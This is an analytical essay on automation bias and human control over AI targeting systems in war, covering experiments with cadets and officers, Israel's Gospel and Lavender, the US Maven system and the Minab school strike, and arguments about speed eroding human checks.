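In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a 12-minute test. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then classified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture obscured.

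After most of their first answers, the cadets received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The adviser was briefly described to them as either extensively tested or still being tested. In fact, the researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right, so it was wrong about half the time.

The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022. The main analysis covers only the five easier aircraft, for which participants could check the advice against the picture.

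| Easier aircraft, with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice, if those were half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Estimate from the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
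| Accuracy in the practice round | 77% | 52% |

The rates of 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians look low partly because the denominator includes trials in which the AI was right. The regression uses only trials with wrong advice, which roughly doubles both rates. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

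The figure of about 45 per cent for rejecting correct advice needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as changing one's answer to match it. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, and then received the same answer from the AI, had nothing to change. Judging by the counts, they seem to have scored such cadets as rejecting the advice. If the advice was correct in half of the 516 trials, or 258, then 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 89 per cent of the time.

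If participants' first answers were as accurate as they had been during practice, about 199 of the cadets' 258 first answers would already have been right and 59 would have needed correcting. Cadets changed their answer in 29 trials (258 − 229), so they refused good advice about half the time they needed it. The same calculation gives a refusal rate of about 80 per cent for civilians. These are rough estimates because the timed rounds were harder than the practice, but they cast doubt on the finding that both groups were equally averse to the AI.

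A commander would probably find it more useful to know how often the AI's advice led someone to abandon a correct answer. Under the same assumption, this happened in about 10 per cent of the cadets' opportunities (20 of 199) and 35 per cent of the civilians' (143 of 414).

The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than chance when there are only two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a tested source, so some of the difference may reflect skill at recognising aircraft. In the regression, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, but weaker participants start with fewer correct answers to give up, which could hide the effect of skill.

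Defense One (2026) presented the study as good news, showing that training can make cadets suitably sceptical of AI. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely cause but acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because they had no group of untrained cadets. West Point also selects its students, and the civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets knew more about AI, but that knowledge made no significant difference in the regression.

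Only 45 per cent of the 529 cadets invited took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and the volunteers may have been more careful than the rest. The test also covered only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. It could not measure whether people fail to act when a machine gives no advice, because participants who received none could not revise their answers.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Deferring more to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy, so a vendor's unfounded claim of extensive testing might have the same effect.

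### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger survey by two of the same researchers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge and experience tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

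The survey is weaker evidence about experts, because only 25 of its 9,000 respondents answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. The West Point regression did not show the same pattern, but it tested whether reliance steadily rises or falls with knowledge, so it would probably miss a curve that changes direction. If the curve does apply to officers, a brief introduction to AI could make a sceptical officer overconfident.

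Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a fair substitute for military personnel because they saw no reason why the two groups would differ at identifying aircraft. The cadets' results weaken that argument. Most research on automation bias uses civilians, so the cadets' results are a reason for caution in applying that research to armed forces. Cadets may also be a poor guide to how colonels would behave.

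### Strike approvals in Israel

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, examines decisions closer to those that worry critics. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky and his colleagues Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Participants considered whether to approve strikes, using intelligence from either the software or human officers. Their earlier description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective or would prefer human judgement.

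According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike based on intelligence produced by humans than by the software, especially if the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). More detailed information eliminated the gap. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that features explaining the AI's recommendations led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully. It gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much they matter.

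The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. But comparing approval rates for AI and human recommendations can't show whether people relied on the AI more than its accuracy warranted. Suppose that 60 of every 100 recommendations are sound, whether they come from a human or the AI. If officers approve 80 of the human recommendations and 70 of the AI's, they are more sceptical of the AI, yet they still approve at least ten bad strikes on its advice. To rule out overreliance, a study has to compare approvals with the right answers, as the West Point test did.

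Fuller information may also have had its effect because participants used the details to check the recommendation, which would be an improvement, or simply because the details made it more persuasive. An experiment could test this by attaching equally full explanations to wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or took too much mental effort made misplaced trust more likely.

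Participants face no consequences for refusing a simulated strike. In a war, the target may escape and later kill someone, and a superior may ask why the officer refused. The scepticism found in the study could therefore be weaker in real operations, although real responsibility for civilian deaths might instead strengthen it. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

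### Shooting decisions in Australia

In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each acted as the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, and had to shoot or hold fire. In one series of clips, a person near friendly troops carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels that imitated those of an image-recognition program and could be right or wrong.

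The labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group and got the same result.

| Labels on the clip | Correct decisions, clear footage (54 people) | Correct decisions, blurred footage (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

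*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, attributes these percentages to the first series of clips, but their averages match the rates for both series combined.

A real effect can fail to reach significance, particularly in a small experiment. The 27 people in the blurred round made 324 decisions, or about 108 for each type of label. With so few decisions, the difference between two rows has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so wrong labels could have done considerable harm without the researchers detecting it. The margin in the clear round is about 8 points. Participants in the blurred round reported that wrong labels had affected their decisions negatively in 45 per cent of cases, and that correct ones had helped in 38 per cent.

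Ignoring the machine was more dangerous in this experiment than deferring to it. The statistical model estimates that, with clear footage, the gunners made the right decision about a person in military clothing 94 per cent of the time if he held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time if he held the camera, which had an unusual shape. They therefore shot the man with the camera about two times in three, and correct labels from the machine did not reduce this error. They also remained highly confident when they were wrong.

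Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, offer two likely reasons. The participants could see the person for themselves, and the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. Either would encourage people to rely on their own eyes, so the study is weak evidence of how an officer would act when seeing only a symbol on a map.

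### Senior officers' opinions

Evidence about more senior officers consists mainly of what they say. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for higher posts. The survey, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), varied the features of an AI system for strategic decisions to estimate how much each affected trust. Officers trusted AI more if it served a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left humans some control and came under international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Lushenko cites a 2025 study of senior British officers whose attitudes depended on largely similar considerations.

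These results suggest that officers do not admire machines uncritically. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a similar finding by Lushenko, that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a powerful enemy. But Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve such systems even when they don't trust them. An officer might do this because the alternative is slower or because a superior expects it, and a survey of attitudes would record only the distrust.

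### Why the results differ

The evidence available to participants probably explains much of the pattern. At West Point and in Australia, people could look at the aircraft or the person and judge for themselves, so a machine's opinion added little. The Israeli participants were judging intelligence about a target, so the source mattered more, and the difference between sources disappeared when they received more detail. If so, officers should rely on software most when they have almost nothing else to go on.

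High stakes can make officers either less or more willing to follow a machine's advice. Heavy collateral damage made the Israeli participants warier of the AI, as earlier research on risky decisions would predict. But an air defence crew that distrusts a warning may die if the warning is true, so high stakes could make that crew more willing to act on the software's advice. The Israeli experiment tested how participants responded to the danger of striking the wrong target, so it provides little evidence about how officers respond to the danger of failing to fire.

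Workload was light in all three military experiments because participants had only one decision to attend to. The West Point test added a few seconds of time pressure, but only for a simple task. Horowitz and Kahn treat time pressure as a well-established cause of automation bias, since someone with no time to check the advice has to decide largely on trust whether to accept it.

Experience with AI in general is also different from experience with a particular system. Squadron leaders who flew F-35s despite ALIS flagging them for grounding had learned over months which of its warnings to ignore. A cadet who sees ten aircraft cannot learn where a system tends to fail. Long experience with a system could improve an officer's judgement of it or make him careless.

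A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, suggests that carelessness is a serious possibility. In the experiments they reviewed, people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If software is wrong once in 50 cases and each check takes five minutes, an officer spends more than four hours on checks for each mistake he finds. After a few weeks of finding almost nothing, he will probably check less.

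The decline in checking can cancel the gain in accuracy from better software. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its users catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, so 2 per cent of its answers are uncorrected errors. A new version is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, but the users stop checking. The rate of uncorrected errors is still 2 per cent, although the users have saved a great deal of time, which may be worthwhile.

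The military experiments could not produce this kind of complacency, because the advice at West Point was wrong about half the time and the Australian labels were also often wrong. Researchers use high error rates because a participant who sees ten cases from a system with a 2 per cent error rate has only an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^10) of encountering any mistake. The experiments therefore show how people treat an unreliable system that is new to them, but headquarters are more likely to have trouble with a reliable one they have used for a year.

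### From one recommendation to a working headquarters

The experiments give good reason to doubt that officers obey every recommendation. They do not establish that commanders who use such systems keep control of their decisions, because nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a serving commander and a whole staff used one for weeks. Kahn and colleagues recommend experiments on teams and on mid- and late-career officers.

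The West Point experiment also encouraged independence because cadets had to give their own answer before they heard the AI's, and people are often reluctant to abandon a view they have just stated. A Maven user typically sees an object and the yellow box around it at the same time. He has no earlier opinion to defend, so he may accept a wrong label that he would have rejected in the cadets' test.

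None of these experiments had the machine hide an option from participants. The cadets knew that an aircraft was either friendly or hostile, and the Australian gunners could always hold their fire. A commander who rejected every listed plan would count as independent in a test of deference, even if the software had already dropped the best one.

Sceptical officers also need time to check the software's advice, and staff cuts can leave them without it. Suppose the software recommends 50 targets a day and each takes half an hour to examine properly. Examining them all would take 25 hours, slightly more than three officers can work in eight-hour shifts. If only one officer remains, he can examine about 16 and must decide on the other 34 with little more than the software's summary, however much he distrusts it.

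Even officers who reject many of the targets they are shown can approve far more strikes than before if an AI system proposes enough targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 90 per cent of the human process's targets and only 60 per cent of the AI system's, they would approve 90 strikes a year with the former and 10,950 with the latter. He considers this growth in numbers a more profound risk than automation bias, though his argument is theoretical and not based on experiments.

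A cadet could also check the AI's answer against a picture of the aircraft that did not depend on the AI. In a headquarters, the map and the target list may both rely on the same mistaken report. An officer who compares them and finds that they agree may then approve the strike with more confidence than one who never compared them.

Commanders can also order their subordinates to rely on the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer might follow such a procedure because he was ordered to, even if he had resisted all the wrong advice in the aircraft test.

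## What did human approval consist of in Gaza and Iran?

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran both used software to propose targets, and both say that people made the final decisions. Neither has published records of what those people examined or for how long. The public evidence is mostly anonymous officers' accounts, official statements and leaks from a Pentagon inquiry, so some of the steps between the software's proposals and the strikes are not publicly known.

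### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army used at least two such systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender recommended people. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the army until January 2023, said later that year that the Gospel had produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021. People had previously found about 50 a year. He said the army had attacked half of the new targets.

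According to the army's website, the Gospel gives an intelligence researcher a recommendation, and the aim is for it to match the researcher's own identification completely. A match is reassuring only if the researcher worked from different evidence. One officer told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, that staff followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

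In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender in +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The Guardian ran the same testimony, which Abraham had shared with it, so its report does not independently confirm the claims. The army denied the central claims.

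| Point in dispute | The officers' account | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack |
| What the human check involved | Mostly confirming that the person was a man | An independent examination of whether the target met legal definitions and army rules |
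| How long it took | About 20 seconds a name | No figure |
| Harm to civilians | Advance permission to kill 15 or 20 for one junior militant | A separate assessment for each target |

The army and the officers could both be partly right, because the army described what its directives require, while the officers gave their account of what had happened. That account also comes from only six people, who cannot speak for every unit.

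One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour a name. However, the published accounts do not establish how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

The officer checked that the target was a man. Because the militant groups' armed wings had no women, this could reveal that the software had followed the wrong phone. It would not catch a man listed because he shared a militant's name, or a civil defence worker listed because his pattern of calls resembled a fighter's. Abraham's sources said Lavender made both kinds of mistake. If 10 names in every 100 are wrong and two of those belong to women, the check removes those two and leaves eight wrong names among 98.

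### Thresholds as command decisions

Later reporting focused more on rules that senior officers had set. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the army had once required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. Citing the same article, Kahn and colleagues conclude in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

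That footnote contains no new evidence about review times, and the two explanations are compatible. Abraham's own sources said that senior officers approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after the army checked several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. They also said the cutoff score for treating someone as a militant changed over time. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on each name because their superiors had already accepted the list's error rate.

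Suppose a strict cutoff lists 10,000 people, and 95 per cent of them are militants. The other 500 are not. A looser cutoff lists 37,000 people, of whom 90 per cent are militants and 3,700 are not. A commander who hears only the two percentages learns that accuracy has dropped by five points, but the number of people wrongly listed has risen more than sevenfold. (The figures of 37,000 and 90 per cent come from Abraham's sources, who may not have been describing the same list.)

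The 90 per cent figure also depends on how the army checked the sample. If officers compared the names with the same intelligence that had produced the scores, they would have counted some of the software's mistakes as correct.

A second threshold concerned civilian deaths. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the army's leadership had issued an order on 7 October 2023 allowing mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier Gaza wars, officers could approve many strikes only if they expected no civilian casualties. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said its methods remained lawful.

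A commander who sets such numbers makes one real decision that governs thousands of brief approvals, provided he knows how many people a lower cutoff will add and how many of them are likely to be civilians. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, the cutoff determined most outcomes and the later approvals changed little. If the army's account is right, analysts could remove people who should not have been on the list, but the cutoff still affected whose files they opened. An inquiry that questioned only the analysts would miss whoever chose the cutoff.

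### Maven's role in Iran

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. CSIS does not explain the comparison, and the number of targets a force can strike also depends on its missiles, aircraft and prior planning. The total reached 5,500 by 11 March. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's later count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

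The fullest account of how officers chose those targets is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials, some of whom took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. Staff put possible targets into Maven along with their existing classifications, such as Revolutionary Guard facility. According to Klare, commanders could then use the software to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.

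In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven. Proposed targets then went through further stages of review. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews have traditionally taken part in the targeting process, but the investigation does not establish how many of them examined any given target in February. After a strike, staff could use the software to review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

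Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in a video briefing on 11 March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also said that humans retain the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His statement is about formal authority, so it would be true whether an officer studied satellite images for an hour or approved a list he had barely read.

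### How much time was there for each target?

The number of strikes gives a rough idea of the workload. One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 1.44 minutes for each. Twenty people would have 28.8 person-minutes per target if they all worked the full 24 hours, or 9.6 if each worked eight hours.

| Period, counting 28 February as the first day | Targets struck | Average per day | One approver working nonstop | Twenty people working round the clock |
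|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.44 minutes | 28.8 person-minutes |
| To 11 March (12 days) | 5,500 | 458 | 3.1 minutes | 63 person-minutes |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | 4.2 minutes | 84 person-minutes |

These figures do not measure how long anyone spent on a target. Officers had prepared many of the first day's targets before the war began, and an unknown number of people shared the work. If 200 people had spent ten eight-hour days on the first 1,000 targets, they would have spent an average of 16 person-hours on each. A commander in the same campaign could then have approved the whole list in a two-hour briefing, an average of 7.2 seconds per target.

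Reviewers may have had less time after the first day, although the table suggests they had more. As the force used up the targets it had prepared before the war, more of the remaining targets were probably new, and officers would have had to find, check and approve them within days or hours.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. UN investigators counted 157 dead, according to the newsletter writer Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, while Iranian state media reported 168.

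The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. However, Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Shalev, Cooper said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017 it had its own entrances and was walled off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven under that label, and it became one of the recommended targets for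 the first day.

Accounts of AI's part in the error differ. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and blamed human error. In September the officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on Maven's AI among several causes. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

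These accounts are consistent if the staff trusted the software to perform a check that nobody had assigned to it. They would then have made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. That would not mean the software misidentified the school as a barracks or selected it as a target, and no published finding establishes either. The old label might have led to the same strike without Maven, just as outdated databases led to the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has caught some anomalies.

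The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had not involved them. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory. At half an hour a target, ten people would need 50 hours each to review 1,000 targets, and one person would need 500. The Los Angeles Times notes that a review might still have missed the school. A reviewer might have spotted it in a few minutes by looking at the 2018 image, but not by spending an extra hour on the same database.

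A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The US State Department rejected the findings. The findings don't establish how much the software contributed.

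The claim that staff relied too much on Maven so far rests on unnamed officials. The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike might settle the question, but the department has not released it. Officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic, still described the causes as undisclosed.

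### Does a larger supply of lawful targets weaken restraint?

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that software could make a war more destructive even if every approval were sound. The law of war does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies hold back for moral, practical or operational reasons, and sometimes because they lack the capacity to do more. Software that quickly finds targets weakens this last limit and brings what armies do closer to the most the law allows.

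The rule of proportionality does little to prevent this. Officers apply it by comparing the civilian harm they expect from an attack with the military advantage, usually one attack at a time. Suppose they expect each lawful strike to kill two civilians. A hundred such strikes would kill about 200 civilians and 10,000 would kill about 20,000, but no officer approving a single strike has to consider the total.

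The argument works only if a shortage of targets is what holds an army back. Some evidence suggests this was true of Israel, since the Guardian reported in December 2023 that the Israeli air force had run out of targets in earlier Gaza wars. It also reported that Israel struck 5,000 to 6,000 targets in the 51 days of the 2014 war and 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023. The daily rate therefore rose roughly fourfold, from about 110 to about 430.

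The fourfold rise is large, but far smaller than the roughly 180-fold rise in Shereshevsky's hypothetical comparison of human and AI targeting. The software probably accounts for only part of the fourfold rise. Israel was responding to the deadliest attack in its history, and it adopted broader aims and looser rules on civilian deaths at the same time as it expanded its use of AI.

In Iran, munitions, aircraft or deliberate choice probably limited the number of US strikes. US forces struck an average of 342 targets a day, far fewer than the 1,000 recommendations an hour that the NGA's director claimed for Maven. Recommendations and targets are not the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the supply of targets was not the limit. Once software supplies more targets than a force can strike, adding more should have little effect on the number of strikes.

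A larger supply of targets could reduce civilian deaths. A commander who has to destroy 20 targets and knows of only 20 must accept the risk to civilians at each one, but if software finds 50, he can choose the 20 with the lowest risk. This works only if the number of strikes stays fixed and someone has reliable estimates of civilian harm. There is reason to doubt that the number stayed fixed in either campaign, because the officer who spoke to +972 felt pressure to produce as many targets as possible, and the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first day.

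Shereshevsky acknowledges that armies might cause as much destruction without such software. Russian forces destroyed much of Grozny in 1999 and 2000 without it. His argument is about armies that look for a lawful reason for each strike, so Grozny doesn't refute it, but the case shows that a shortage of identified targets will not restrain an army willing to bomb whole districts.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes to harm civilians only when the target has high value. They recognise that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high value, and that defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians.

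Neither rule would limit the total if an army made thousands of strikes that each stayed below the threshold. A daily cap would limit it. The New York Times reported that the Israeli army's leadership set one on 8 October 2023, allowing strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and removed it two days later.

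## Does faster war force commanders to defer to machines?

The hurried approvals that officers described in Gaza and the pace of the first day in Iran may both have been avoidable. But a well-known argument holds that commanders will eventually have to defer to machines, because an army that stops to check its software will lose to one that doesn't. Machines help an enemy find a target, choose a response and act faster, so the enemy can do more in each minute a commander spends thinking. Headquarters start to cut steps that take time and seldom find a fault, which are usually checks. Eventually officers routinely approve the software's recommendations, although nobody decided to hand over control and the commander still has all his legal powers.

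### American and Chinese origins

Adams (2001) made an early American version of the argument that faster war forces commanders to defer to machines, in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal. The Chinese version dates from at least March 2016, when Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human minds can no longer keep up with the fighting. Kania (2017) explains in *Battlefield Singularity* that commanders would then move from being "in the loop", where they take part in each decision, to "on the loop", where they keep ultimate authority but leave individual decisions to machines.

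The retired US Marine general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain used the word "hyperwar" in 2017, according to the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*. In an extract published by FORCE, they define it as a conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the OODA loop. The loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of how fighters make decisions. Husain had a commercial interest in the idea because he founded an AI company, SparkCognition.

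Chinese and American writers have learned from each other. Kania reports that Chinese analysts closely studied Deep Green, an American research project of the mid-2000s meant to generate courses of action and predict their results faster than an enemy could respond. The American analyst Paul Scharre later used the term "singularity" himself, in a book excerpt published as *Hyperwar*.

Most of the Chinese military writers surveyed in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) wanted humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, partly because Marxist and Maoist teaching treats people as the decisive factor in war. A minority thought the speed and complexity of war would eventually displace human commanders. The survey covered 52 articles published in Chinese state, party and army media between 2017 and 2020. On New Year's Eve 2024 the Chinese army's newspaper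 warned against relying too heavily on AI (*Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?*, The Week, 2025). According to DT Next, it preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". Newspaper articles do not prove what Chinese units do, but they give little support to the claim that China has already decided to remove humans from command.

The argument is most convincing in a limited form. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* accepts that people add value in planning, intelligence and logistics, and applies the argument only to decisions where the relative speed of attack and defence decides the outcome. In such cases, if an enemy lets machines run the whole decision loop, a commander who insists on approving each shot may lose his ship before approving any.

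### A rule for when to check

Deference can grow even if nobody's opinion of the software changes. An officer should check a piece of advice when

p × L > D,

where p is the chance that the check finds an error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose p is 5 per cent and L is 100. The check is then worth 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the delay costs 3, the officer should check. If a faster enemy raises that cost to 8, he should not. He now defers to the software more often, although its advice has not improved.

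This differs from the automation bias that researchers looked for at West Point and in Israel. The officer may know exactly how unreliable the software is and still be right to skip the check. Training him to be more sceptical would not help, because he isn't misjudging the software.

Checks usually get shorter before they disappear. Suppose the first minute of checking has a 3 per cent chance of finding an error, the second adds 1.5 percentage points and the third adds 0.5. With L still at 100, those minutes are worth 3, 1.5 and 0.5. If each minute of delay does 1 unit of harm, the officer should check for two minutes. At 2 units he should check for one, and at 4 he should not check at all. An inspector who asked only whether a review took place would notice no change until the checks stopped altogether.

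### How each side's speed raises the other's costs

The harm from delay depends partly on how fast the enemy is. In this example, Red and Blue each take 40 minutes to prepare an action and 20 minutes to check it. The benefit of checking is always 5. The harm to each side from the delay is 180 divided by the length of the other side's cycle in minutes, a formula chosen only for illustration.

| What happens | Red's cycle | Blue's cycle | Cost of checking for Red | Cost of checking for Blue |
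|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides check | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| Blue's new software cuts preparation to 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 | 3 |
| Red stops checking | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 | 4.5 |
| Red gets similar software | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 | 18 |
| Blue stops checking | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 18 | 18 |

Blue bought its software to save staff work and did not plan to stop checking. By the end, neither side is faster than the other, and both act on errors they used to catch. An agreement to resume checking would be fragile. If both sides checked, each would have a 30-minute cycle and lose 6 from the check, so each would still gain by dropping it.

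Red would also stop checking if it wrongly believed that Blue had the new software. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre warns of a similar danger. He denies that an AI arms race exists, but argues that the perception of one could lead countries to cut corners on testing. He also argues that military competition could speed up war and weaken human control.

### Seconds, minutes, days and weeks

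The example is based on the assumption that a faster enemy makes every delay more harmful. How far this is true depends on how much time the commander has to decide.

| Decision | Time available | What a person can do in that time | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds | Stop the system if something is obviously wrong | Strong |
| Attack on a fleeting target | Minutes | Look at the image or ask one question | Depends on the target |
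| Daily air plan | Days | Review the plan and ask for another | Weak |
| Campaign | Weeks or longer | Question the aim and the assumptions | Weakest |

A missile that flies at one kilometre a second and first appears on radar 30 kilometres away will arrive in half a minute. Armed forces accepted long ago that defences may have to fire automatically in that time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had activated that mode. The commander's real decision is where and when to allow automatic fire, and he makes it before the missile appears. That decision can endanger friendly aircraft nearby, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

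For fleeting targets, whether a check is worth the delay varies from case to case. Suppose an enemy launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. It then has about a 15 per cent chance of escaping during a five-minute check (1 − e^(−5/30)). If destroying the launcher is worth 20, the expected loss from the delay is about 3, so a check worth 5 is justified. If destroying it is worth 40, because it is about to fire on a town, the expected loss rises to about 6, which is more than the check is worth.

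Checking an air plan for two hours takes up less than 3 per cent of the present 72-hour cycle. If software cut the cycle to 12 hours, the same check would take up a sixth of the time, so the pressure to skip it would grow, though it would still be far weaker than in missile defence.

Faster staff work matters least in a campaign, because it does not make ships and trucks move faster. If planning takes three days and moving the force takes 21, instant planning shortens the operation from 24 days to 21. A commander who uses one of the three saved days to question the plan still finishes two days sooner.

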